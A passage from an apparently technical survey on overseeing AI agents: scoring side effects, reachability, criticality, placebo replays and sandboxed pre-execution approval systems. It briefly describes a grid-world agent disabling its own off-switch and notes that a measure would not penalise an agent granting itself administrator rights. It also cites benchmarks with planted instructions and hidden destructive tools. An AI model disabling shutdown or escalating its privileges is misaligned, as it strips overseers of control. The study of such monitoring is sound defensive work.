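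This measure would catch many slips that a count of lost files misses, such as a reply to the wrong customer. However, the benchmark's designers wrote an authorisation list for every task, and real requests do not come with one. The measure also records only whether a change was unauthorised and whether anyone outside the organisation could see it, not how much harm it did.

**Amounts affected** are easier to explain to a reviewer. For a refund, the obvious choice is the money paid out. Engineers often call the amount an action can reach its blast radius. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines blast radius as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within the action's scope, and separates it from the probability and severity of harm.

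A count can include a weight for importance. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that checks repairs to failing software services before an agent carries them out. It calculates blast radius as

*B* = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *w*(*s*) · *p*(*s*),

where *w*(*s*) is the share of traffic assigned to service *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s*) is the estimated probability that the repair will degrade it. The sum covers services within a set number of links of the one under repair. A repair with a 10% chance of disrupting a service of weight 1.0 and a 50% chance of disrupting one of weight 0.2 would score 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The system then sorts repairs into low, medium and high risk, with cut-offs based on 50 past incidents. So the measure itself needs no history of failures, but the designers went back to that history to decide what counted as a high value.

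Even a weighted count combines several factors into one number. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging agents' behaviour, rates them separately: how severe the direct harm is, how many people or records the action affects, how sensitive they are, how much else depends on them, and whether anyone can restore them. Permanently deleting 40 cache files rates high for permanence and low for sensitivity, but a simple count of lost files would give it the same score as deleting 40 medical records.

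An overseer could combine such ratings into one number, for example by deciding that a medical record is worth 1,000 cache files. If no such weighting seems defensible, it is better to calculate a separate score for each measure and review the action if any score is high.

A study of automatic judges also favours assessing an agent's actions separately from their effects on the environment. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, had one language model look for harm in the record of an agent's actions and another inspect the changed environment. In two test environments, the first judge found 53% of the confirmed harms, and the two judges together found 94%. On a second benchmark, the figures were 67% and 77%. A single judge with access to both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the judge that saw only the environment.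 Flagging a run when either judge finds harm can also produce more false alarms, so recall alone doesn't show which method is better. But the results suggest that an outcome measure based only on the final state, or only on the actions, will miss many harms.

### Measuring what can no longer be reached

A count of lost files treats a file with a backup in the same way as one without. Krakovna and colleagues instead measured how many future possibilities an action removes. For two states *x* and *y*, let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of *y* from *x*. In the simplest version, this is the probability that the agent could eventually get from *x* to *y* if it tried. If *s* is the state after an action and *s*′ the state if the agent had done nothing, the relative reachability measure is

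*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1 / |𝒮|) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where the sum runs over all possible states and |𝒮| is their number. It is the average loss of reachability.

To apply this idea to the server, an overseer might list four conditions people may want: the application running, the current logs readable, the old logs readable, and free space on the disk. In this example, there are no backups. Deleting all the old logs makes one of the four permanently impossible, so it scores 0.25. Archiving them scores 0. Removing the application directory, which contains all the logs, makes three permanently impossible and scores 0.75.

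An earlier approach was to check only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. This gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small grid world where an agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down left it stuck in a corner, while pushing it to the right took longer but left it movable. The agent could not fully undo either move, so the earlier approach penalised both equally and the agent took the shorter route. With relative reachability, it took the longer, safer route.

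The formula is one-sided, since it ignores any increase in reachability. The team also tried a two-sided version, which penalises increases as well. In one test, the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise have turned it off. Doing so gave it more options, so the one-sided measure applied no penalty, and the agent disabled the switch. The two-sided version prevented this when both versions used a baseline in which the agent did nothing throughout the run. However, it also penalises improvements, which makes it harder for an agent to do anything useful. A one-sided measure would also give no penalty to a software agent that gives itself administrator rights, because doing so loses no files and closes off no options.

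The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical in anything more complex than a grid world. They suggest using a set of representative states, much like the list of four conditions above. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) similarly penalised changes in an agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, and found that even randomly sampled goals helped agents avoid side effects that nobody had specified. It is less clear what a useful random goal would be for a refunds system, so an overseer would probably still have to write the list.

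For software tools, it is more practical to score whether another tool call can undo an action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each call a reversibility score between 0 and 1, based on handwritten rules about which tools reverse which. A plan gets the score of its least reversible step, so one permanent deletion brings the whole plan to zero. The maximum version of the sensitivity score uses the same worst-case reasoning. In tests on simulated customer service tasks, blocking calls that scored below 0.8 improved average task performance in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task area, and often hurt the stronger models. These results show how the rule affected task performance, but not how much harm it prevented.

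Reversibility is also hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original classification. Some of the disagreement was over whether a change is still reversible once an outsider may have seen it. Their experiments also show that an undo can do damage. If a colleague edits a file after the agent does, restoring the old copy removes the colleague's work along with the agent's change. Waghmare and Sufi also point out that a reversible action may cause serious harm before anyone reverses it.

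### Criticality in game-playing agents

The closest formal precedent for the sensitivity score is criticality, which in reinforcement learning means how much the choice of action matters. Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In the video game Pong, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is far away, but one wrong move can lose the point when the ball is close.

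Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. They define the true criticality of a moment as the expected drop in reward if the agent takes *n* random actions in a row, starting at that moment, and then returns to its normal behaviour:

*c*(*t*, *n*; π) = E<sub>π</sub>[*R*<sub>γ</sub>] − E<sub>π′(*t*, *n*)</sub>[*R*<sub>γ</sub>].

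The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. The altered policy π′(*t*, *n*) is the same except that it acts at random for *n* steps from time *t*. E means the expected value, and *R*<sub>γ</sub> is the total reward from time *t* onwards,

*R*<sub>γ</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …,

in which the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

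To estimate true criticality, the researcher:

1. runs the game with the agent's normal policy up to time *t*;
2. lets the agent continue normally for *h* more steps and records the discounted reward;
3. returns to the state at time *t*, replaces the next *n* actions with random ones, lets the agent play on to the same end point, and repeats this many times with different random actions;
4. subtracts the average reward in step 3 from the reward in step 2.

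Steps 2 to 4 follow the same pattern as the check on a proposed action. Step 3 depends on being able to save and reload the game's state. If that is impossible but the game always responds the same way to the same actions, the researcher can replay it from the start each time. If the state can't be saved and reloaded and the game is unpredictable, the procedure doesn't work.

Grushin and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and followed each run for 459 steps, after which rewards have less than 1% of their original weight. They ran at least ten random trials each time and added more until the margin of error fell to 0.2 points of reward. This is far too slow to do during a game, so they paired it with a **proxy criticality** that can be computed immediately from the output of the agent's neural network. For APE-X agents, the proxy was the gap between the highest and lowest values the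 network assigned to the available actions, and for A3C agents it was the gap between the highest and lowest log probabilities.

The proxy is only loosely related to true criticality, and its units are hard for a human supervisor to interpret. The team therefore ran 1,000 games for each combination of agent and game, measured the proxy and the true criticality at one moment in each, and estimated how large the drop in reward might be for each proxy value. They used these estimates to calculate a **safety margin**, the number of random actions the agent can take before the chance of losing more than a chosen amount exceeds about 5%. Suppose that, for a certain proxy value, 95% of drops are below 0.3 points after one random action, 0.6 after two, 0.9 after four and 1.4 after eight. If a supervisor can tolerate a loss of 1 point, the safety margin is four actions.

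Collecting the data for two games and two types of agent took about a week on one desktop machine, but looking up a margin was then almost instantaneous. On games held back for testing, the actual drop stayed within its 95% bound at least 93% of the time.

The best-known result comes from Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player shoots at enemy ships. In 47% of the cases where an A3C agent lost its ship, its safety margin one step earlier was among the lowest 5%. For the APE-X agent, the figure was 22%. If margins were unrelated to losses, both figures would be about 5%. An earlier two-page paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), had reported both. These results suggest that supervising a small share of decisions could prevent a large share of losses, but nobody tested this by having a supervisor step in. A supervisor who stepped in only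 one step before the loss might be too late to save the ship.

The precedent also shares a weakness with the one-sided score in the disk example. If the agent's own choice is already disastrous, random actions may do no worse, so true criticality is low. In Beamrider the proxy often gave a warning anyway, probably because the network had learned from similar situations in which the choice did matter. Grushin and colleagues considered comparing the agent with the best possible policy instead, but finding that policy is often harder than the original problem. An overseer with a short list of alternatives can roughly approximate this comparison by subtracting the smallest loss on the list from the proposed action's loss. For removing the application, that gives 1,000 − 230 = 770 files.

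The paper also explains why the sensitivity score doesn't use variance. Variance measures how much outcomes differ from their own average, whereas the score measures how much they differ from the outcome of the action the agent is about to take. Suppose an agent has 21 possible actions. In one situation, its chosen action earns 100 points and every other action loses 100. In another, the chosen action again earns 100, but the rewards for all 21 actions are spread evenly from −100 to 100. Switching to a random other action loses more points on average in the first situation, but the variance there is about 1,814, compared with 3,667 in the second.

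Another option was to test only the action the agent itself considers worst, but it was rejected because the agent may be wrong about which action that is. The maximum version of the sensitivity score avoids this problem as long as the overseer runs all the alternatives instead of asking the agent to pick the most dangerous one.

The Beamrider figures come from small networks trained to play a single game, so they do not show how well a similar score would work for software agents. An Atari game has only a handful of possible actions, so a random one is a mistake an agent could plausibly make, but a random shell command is usually nonsense. The game also supplies a reward at every step. True criticality needs such a reward function, and most work on a company's servers has none. The outcome measure has to replace it, and that measure usually covers only part of what people care about.

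In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied criticality to language model agents that search the web to answer questions, where the reward depends on the final answer. They returned to 294 points in the agents' searches, resampled the next action at each, and measured the standard deviation of the final reward. At more than half the points, the choice of action made almost no difference to the reward. At about a tenth, the standard deviation was above 0.4, which is large if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The team used this to focus training on the decisions that mattered, not to flag risky actions.

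The agent's uncertainty about its next action served as a low-compute proxy, and was higher on average at the critical points. An overseer could use this uncertainty to decide which actions to test first, but skipping the rest would be risky because a confident agent can still be wrong.

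## Separating the effect of an edit from chance

If an overseer edits an action and the agent then gets a worse outcome, the edit may not be the cause, because the agent might have done worse on that run anyway. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 over three runs, even though the software started in the same state each time and nobody had edited anything.

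### Why identical runs end differently

Much of the variation comes from the model. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses words. At temperature 0 a model always takes the highest-scoring token, so two runs should match, but on shared servers they often don't. In an experiment that Mahale cites, 1,000 requests with the same prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes most of this to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which token scores highest. When the experimenters used software whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts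 were identical.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). For one model, two runs on the same task typically first differed at the 5th token with normal sampling and at the 56th at temperature 0. Such a difference can determine whether a run succeeds. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

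Tools can also behave differently from one run to the next. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a run in which Wikipedia answered a request normally, but refused it on replay because there had been too many requests. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists retries, timeouts and delays as sources of variation.

Small differences can then accumulate. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. After an agent called a tool that most successful runs did not use, the chance that its next call was also unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) illustrates that two runs may call the same tools in the same order but with different arguments, so chance can even produce the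 same kind of change as an edit rule.

If a language model judges the outcomes, it adds variation of its own. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the standard deviations of two models' scores were 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points across complete reruns, and still 0.9 and 0.8 across reruns of the judge alone on the same recordings. Counting files or money instead avoids this variation.

Restoring the exact state makes a rerun more repeatable, but chance can still change the result. Luan and colleagues replayed 536 failed runs at temperature 0. The same failure recurred 68% of the time when they restarted the task from the beginning, and 81% of the time when they first reproduced the recorded history up to the point of failure. They also restarted 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. An overseer who had edited an action before one of those failed attempts could easily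 have blamed the edit for the failure.

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) report an experiment where the effect of an edit is hard to separate from chance. While a small language model browsed live websites, they removed its chosen first action from the list of options and had it choose again. One step later, the edited and original runs picked the same next action only 28% of the time, and the overlap between the words on their pages was 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The edit probably caused much of this difference, since it forced a different first action. But the comparison doesn't include a rerun with the list intact, so we can't tell how much the runs would have differed without the edit.

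### Subtracting a placebo replay

The missing control is a placebo replay, which repeats the agent's own action and lets it continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, made this part of a benchmark that asks language models to repair an agent's failed run by changing one action. The agent works in a simulated back office of an online shop, where it can issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. The protocol works as follows:

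1. Record a complete run, including everything the tools returned.
2. Restore the state just before step *t* by executing all the earlier actions again, and check that every tool response matches the recording exactly.
3. Execute a replacement action *a*′ in place of the agent's own action *a*<sub>*t*</sub>.
4. Let the same agent, with the same settings, continue until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Do this five times.
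5. Restore the same state, execute *a*<sub>*t*</sub> itself, and let the agent continue five more times. These are the placebo replays.
6. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

If *Y*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 when continuation *j* succeeds and 0 when it fails, the estimated effect is

(1/5) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *Y*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*, *a*′) − (1/5) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *Y*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>).

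To see how much the placebo matters, Canale and Soulis picked a random step in each of 62 failed runs and replaced the agent's action with the same action. The agent then completed the task 27.7% of the time, so without a placebo, an intervention that did nothing would have seemed to fix more than a quarter of the failures. With the placebo subtracted, the effect was −0.6 points. It had to be close to zero because the intervention and the placebo executed the same action. Shah explains that a meaningless replay can look useful because restarting from an early step makes the agent take every later decision again, including the one that mattered.

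One case shows how much depends on the choice of edit. An agent was handling a customer's claim for late deliveries, and its 44-step run failed only because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen language models each proposed one change:

| Step | Replacement action | Successes | Placebo successes | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A rewritten email (seven models) | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
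| 43 | A rewritten email (two models) | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a certain order (two models) | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order (one model) | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 (one model) | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

The refund at step 42 differs from the original in a single argument, much like the edits an overseer would make. It scored 0/5 and the placebo scored 3/5, so the edit looks harmful. Without the placebo, it would have looked as if the edit had only failed to help.

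The placebo results also differ between neighbouring steps, probably in part because the placebo at step 43 sends the faulty email again, whereas the placebo at step 42 repeats the refund and leaves the agent free to write a better email. With only five runs, chance could also explain much of the difference. An overseer therefore needs separate placebo replays for each action under review, but can use the same replays for all the alternatives to that action.

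Canale and Soulis had a checker that specified the correct final state, including the exact amount of each refund and the required content of each email, so it could mark every continuation as a success or a failure. An overseer running a label-free check has no such checker and must replace *Y* with an outcome measure such as money paid. Here, that measure would register the extra €9.60 from the refund edit, but not the rewritten emails that determined whether the task succeeded.

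They also removed the least stable runs, keeping a failed run only if at most 20% of its placebo replays succeeded and a successful run only if at least 80% did. This left 103 of 143 candidates. An overseer, however, has to judge every action the agent proposes, even when its consequences are unpredictable.

### Why the sensitivity score needs a noise floor

Subtracting a placebo works well when the effect can be positive or negative, because chance pushes it up about as often as down. The basic sensitivity score ignores the sign, so chance can only add to it.

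Suppose an agent succeeds half the time regardless of the edit, and the overseer compares five runs of the original action with five runs of an alternative. The two success rates will differ by about 25 percentage points on average, even though the edit has no effect. The maximum score across several alternatives is even less reliable, because with ten alternatives there is about a 51% chance that at least one differs from the original by 60 percentage points or more.

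One remedy is to run a second batch of placebo replays and treat it as if it were another alternative. If *Ȳ*<sub>0</sub> and *Ȳ*<sub>0</sub>′ are the average outcomes of the two placebo batches, the corrected score is

*S*<sub>corrected</sub> = *S* − E[*d*(*Ȳ*<sub>0</sub>′, *Ȳ*<sub>0</sub>)],

where E means the average over many pairs of batches. A single pair gives only a rough estimate, so it is better to pool results from similar actions. For the maximum, the overseer should subtract the largest gap among as many placebo batches as there are alternatives. Mahale proposes a simple rule for reporting: nobody should report an effect smaller than the variation found by replaying the run with nothing changed.

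### How many runs it takes

If the true success rate is *p*, the standard error of the rate observed in *n* runs is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With five runs and a true rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 22 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 32 points, so a 95% interval would extend roughly 62 points either way. In the refund case above, a gap as large as 0/5 versus 3/5 would occur about 17% of the time even if the edit made no difference. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 10 points would take 50 runs of each version.

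Benchmarks need fewer runs per task than an overseer does, because they average over many tasks and an overseer has to decide about one action at a time. When Canale and Soulis rescored their models using one continuation instead of five, the scores moved by only 3.2 points on average, since each score covers 62 failures.

A random sample of alternatives can miss rare disasters. If a share *p* of the plausible alternatives is disastrous, the chance that *n* random ones include none of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

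| Share of alternatives that are disastrous | Chance that 20 samples miss them all | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

After 20 harmless samples, an overseer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of the alternatives are disastrous. This limit applies to alternatives drawn at random, for example by asking the agent to choose again. An overseer who runs every edit on a fixed list doesn't depend on chance, but can still miss a slip that isn't on the list.

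A full test soon requires a lot of computation. Testing ten alternatives and the original action, with five continuations each, takes 55 rollouts for one proposed action. The runs in ReplayRCA contain 17 checkpoints on average, each just before an action that the agent can't undo. Testing all of them would take 935 rollouts per run. The continuations in that study averaged about 6.3 steps, so this would add roughly 5,900 steps to a task that takes about 66. The entire study used 6,258 continuations, enough to test fewer than seven runs this way.

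### Ways to spend less

**One-step rollouts** reduce computation the most. The overseer executes the edited action, measures the result and stops there, so the agent's later choices add no noise. A delete command run twice on the same snapshot will normally remove the same files both times, so one run of each version is usually enough. That makes 11 tool executions per action, or 187 for a run with 17 checkpoints, and none of them involves the language model.

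One-step rollouts miss delayed harm unless the overseer adds a fixed follow-up, such as restarting the service in the sandbox. They also leave out later steps in which the agent might notice and repair a mistake, so they may overstate the danger of some edits. It seems sensible to run them first and use full continuations only for actions whose harm depends on what the agent does next.

The overseer can also **test only mutating actions**. The figure of 935 rollouts is already roughly based on this restriction, and testing all 66 steps would take 3,630. A mistaken lookup can lead to a bad refund, but the overseer can still stop the refund when the agent proposes it. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method for training software agents, also branches only at selected decisions.

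**Shared random seeds** reduce the noise in each comparison. A seed is the starting value of a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the original and edited runs experience the same lucky and unlucky events, much of the luck cancels out when the overseer subtracts one outcome from the other:

Var(*Y*<sub>1</sub> − *Y*<sub>0</sub>) = Var(*Y*<sub>1</sub>) + Var(*Y*<sub>0</sub>) − 2 Cov(*Y*<sub>1</sub>, *Y*<sub>0</sub>).

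If the two outcomes have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, one pair of runs with shared seeds estimates the edit's effect as precisely as five pairs with separate seeds. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) gave every branch the same random events from the game, which cut the spread between branches by 69%, although the game-playing agents still sampled their actions independently. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) saves the state of every random number generator in its snapshots. Sharing random draws changes the variance of its estimated effects but not their expected values.

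However, reusing a seed can fail when the branches take different paths. Suppose the first random number determines whether an upload times out and the second determines how long a database takes to reply. If an edited plan skips the upload, the database gets the first number instead, and the numbers for all later events shift too. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo (2026) recommends calculating each random number from the seed and the name of the event, which would give the database the same number in both branches.

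Language models are harder to synchronise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that shared randomness can reduce the number of samples needed to compare models, and *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies shared randomness to training agents. But the benefit shrinks as the two contexts diverge. In Mahale's calculations, when the two branches' token probabilities differed by 18%, the best possible method made them choose the same token only 82% of the time. If that held at every token, the first ten tokens would all match only about 14% of the time.

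Shared randomness can also hide a real effect. In another version of Mahale's four-step chain, the step that copies an earlier choice does the opposite in about one run in ten. In those runs, changing the earlier choice raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other by the same amount, so the measured effect is zero. An overseer should repeat the comparison with several seeds before treating an edit as harmless.

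The overseer can also stop testing early. If the rule is to review any action for which some alternative destroys application files, the first such result is enough to require a review. If one alternative in five is disastrous, random sampling finds one after five tries on average. Clearing an action takes longer, because a few harmless results are weak evidence against rare disasters. The overseer also needs to set the stopping rule beforehand. Checking the results five times along the way, each time with a test designed to give 5% false alarms, raises the overall false alarm rate to about 14%.

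Finally, the overseer can **sample severe edits more often** and correct for this by reweighting the results. Suppose 1% of an agent's slips shorten the path and lose 1,000 extra files, while the rest lose none. The true average is 10 files. With 20 random samples, the estimate is zero 82% of the time and at least 50 otherwise. If the overseer instead makes half the samples path edits, it should weight each of these by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and each of the others by 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The estimate still averages 10, but its standard error falls from about 22 files to 2.2. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 times as many rollouts to match that. The correction depends on knowing how often the agent makes each kind of slip. If path slips really make up 3% of the total, the true average is 30 files, but the estimate will stay near 10 even with more rollouts.

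## Running the alternatives in a sandbox

Every rollout needs its own copy of the environment. The copy has to resemble the real one closely enough for the results to mean something, and a disastrous alternative must not be able to damage anything outside it. Suppose the agent with the nearly full disk proposes to delete the old logs, and the overseer has ten alternatives to try. The overseer would:

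1. Pause the agent and take a snapshot of the server's files and, if running programs matter, of their memory.
2. Make eleven copies from the snapshot, one for the original command and one for each alternative.
3. Run one version in each copy while a tracing tool records the files it touches, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts.
4. Reduce each recording to the outcome measure, such as files lost, and calculate the sensitivity score.
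5. Delete the ten copies that ran alternatives.
6. If the action passes, keep the copy that ran the original command and let the agent continue from there. Otherwise, delete that copy too and return the agent to the snapshot.

Keeping the copy in step 6 means the original command runs only once. If the overseer ran the approved command again on the real server, the result might be different, for instance because a file had changed in the meantime.

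### Running a command before approving it

No published system appears to carry out all six steps for a proposed action. Wu, Chen and colleagues built the closest one, Caper, for coding agents (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026). Caper runs each shell command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. It doesn't run alternatives, so it doesn't produce a sensitivity score, but it has working versions of most of the other parts.

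Caper exists because an approver often can't tell from the text of a command what it will do. Suppose a user asks for a clean rebuild of a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` tool reads its instructions from a file called the Makefile. In one workspace, the `clean` instruction deletes only the `build` directory, which the second half of the command recreates. In another, it deletes the source code and the project's history.

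Each task has its own Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Caper disables the container's network connection and limits its memory. When the agent proposes a command, Caper takes a snapshot of the container and runs the command under `strace`, which logs system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. Caper also compares the files before and after the command runs. The agent doesn't see any output yet.

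The log typically runs to tens of kilobytes, most of it routine, so Caper condenses it into an effects report of at most 8 kilobytes. The report covers:

- files the command created, changed or deleted, with a short excerpt of the changes in small text files;
- connections it attempted, and which files the same process had read beforehand;
- what it printed;
- any credential files it read, but not the secrets in them;
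- how many events the report leaves out.

In one case, the agent ran a script called `check-deps.py` that came with the project. The log was 165 kilobytes and the report was 3.4 kilobytes. According to the report, the script had read `.env`, a file that holds credentials, and then tried to reach three outside addresses. A language model acting as the approver compared this behavior with the user's request and blocked the command.

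When the approver allows a command, Caper keeps the container as the command left it and passes the output to the agent. When the approver blocks one, Caper replaces the container with a fresh one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. In another test, a command for updating a database also removed three of its tables, and the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. After the approver blocked the command, the agent backed up the database and ran only the update script.

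### How much it helps to see the effects

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. One was *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which has 716 tasks in Docker workspaces. Each combines a reasonable request with an opportunity to do harm. In 289 tasks, a file or tool output contains planted instructions. In 186, there is no attacker, but the agent can take a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the other 241, a README file, comment or setting indicates that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

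Fixed rules check each run for harmful commands and changes, and a language model can flag harms the rules missed but cannot overrule the rules. The best of the 13 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 (since superseded), did harm in 54.7% of its runs, not counting those where it failed at the task or refused without good reason. The Caper tests used the 682 tasks that need only shell commands.

The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, hides the harm inside a tool. A user asks the agent to run the project's own tool, for example to copy a website to a test directory. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The tool may be a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Blocking a safe twin is always a mistake, so an approver cannot score well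 by blocking everything.

| Approval system | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper's approver without the effects report | – | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper led to less harm than all six existing systems, whose lowest harm rates were 14.8% on SABER and 35.3% on YoloFS-Ext. Unlike Caper, auto mode ran inside Claude Code, so the fairest comparison uses a version of Caper that replaced auto mode's classifier there. With that version, harm fell to 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext.

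The team had also revised SABER's rules after finding false alarms in its own runs. Under the original rules, the gap is similar, with 9.0% for Caper and 16.0% for auto mode.

The effects report accounts for much of the gain on YoloFS-Ext. Without it, the same approver treated almost any tool it couldn't inspect as suspicious and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Predicting the effects did not lower that figure. Removing the excerpts of changed text from the report raised harmful outcomes from 3 to 10 in the tasks where the tool overwrites a file, but hardly changed them in the tasks where it deletes one. An overseer who counts only lost files would also miss overwrites, because an overwritten file still exists.

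On SABER, Caper also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 57.4% with no approval system to 48.6%. The agent more often declined tasks or stopped to ask the user, so the total share of safe outcomes was about the same.

YoloFS shows why the decision should come before the effects become permanent. It lets each command run, shows the agent a summary of the changed files, and leaves the agent to undo any damage. In the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 runs, and 3 of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS did no better than no approval system, partly because nobody can take back a password once a command has sent it.

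These results support running an action before approving it, but they don't show whether running alternatives adds anything. If the agent proposed deleting the old logs, Caper would report that the old logs were gone. The user wanted that, so the approver would probably allow the deletion. An overseer would have to run the version with a shorter path too to find out that it would have removed the application.

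### What ten alternatives would cost

Caper's snapshot, tracing and file comparison add about 0.5 seconds to a command it allows. A blocked command takes about 1.5 seconds because Caper has to start a fresh container. Nobody has timed Caper running alternatives, but these figures allow a rough estimate.

The overseer has to undo every alternative, so each takes about as long as a blocked command. Running ten in sequence would take 10 × 1.5 = 15 seconds, and the original action would add 0.5 seconds if allowed, for a total of 15.5. Using one snapshot for all eleven versions would save about 0.35 seconds per alternative, reducing the total to around 12 seconds. A run with 17 actions to check would take three to five minutes longer.

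This estimate is for short commands, since the median command in Caper's tests ran for 81 milliseconds. Ten versions of a two-minute build would take 20 minutes unless the overseer ran them in parallel. The estimate also leaves out Caper's approver, which typically takes 3.2 seconds per decision, but the alternatives don't need an approver if the outcome measure is a simple count.

### Faster copies

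Creating and restoring copies takes most of the estimated time. The simplest way to copy a workspace is to duplicate every file. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) did this with a 250-megabyte project, which added about 1.8 seconds to a command.

Faster systems use copy-on-write. A new copy starts out sharing all its data with the original, and the system duplicates a piece of data only when one of the two changes it. This works well for agents because each step changes little of the data. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured agents searching for fixes to software bugs. An average step changed 12% of the data in the agent program's memory and about 0.005% of the data in its files.

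DeltaBox stores file changes in layers. To save a checkpoint, it freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top, so a rollback only has to switch layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen duplicate of the running program. Cloning that duplicate copies the index of where the data is, but not the data itself.

DeltaBox has to restore files and memory together. If it restored only the files, a running program might still be relying on file contents that no longer exist.

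| System | Save a checkpoint | Restore it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

DeltaBox's 11-millisecond checkpoint doesn't delay the agent, because the system saves it while the agent waits for the language model to respond. A restore takes 9 milliseconds if the frozen duplicate is no longer available. Starting up to 64 copies from one checkpoint took between 0.55 and 5.1 milliseconds per copy. At that speed, an overseer could have ten copies ready in about 50 milliseconds or less, and the commands' running time would matter far more than the copying time.

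DeltaBox runs its copies inside one virtual machine and separates only the files in the task's own directory. The copies share everything else, and a rollback doesn't restore it. This shortcut is risky for this check because an edit that shortens a path may well reach outside the task's directory, where it could damage files that the other alternatives are using. An overseer who edits paths should therefore give each alternative its own copy of the whole file system.

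DeltaBox also needs a kernel module, a piece of code added to the operating system, which many shared computers don't allow. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the container on a program that imitates the Linux kernel. The system copies a whole running container, including its files, processes, memory and internal network connections, without administrator rights.

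They tested it with Innovus, a commercial program for designing computer chips. Saving a session to disk and loading it into a second copy of the program took 86.5 seconds for a small chip design and 185.7 for a larger one. Forking the running container took 1.0 and 3.0 seconds. They also measured the total memory in use, first right after copying and then after each copy had run checks and edited the design:

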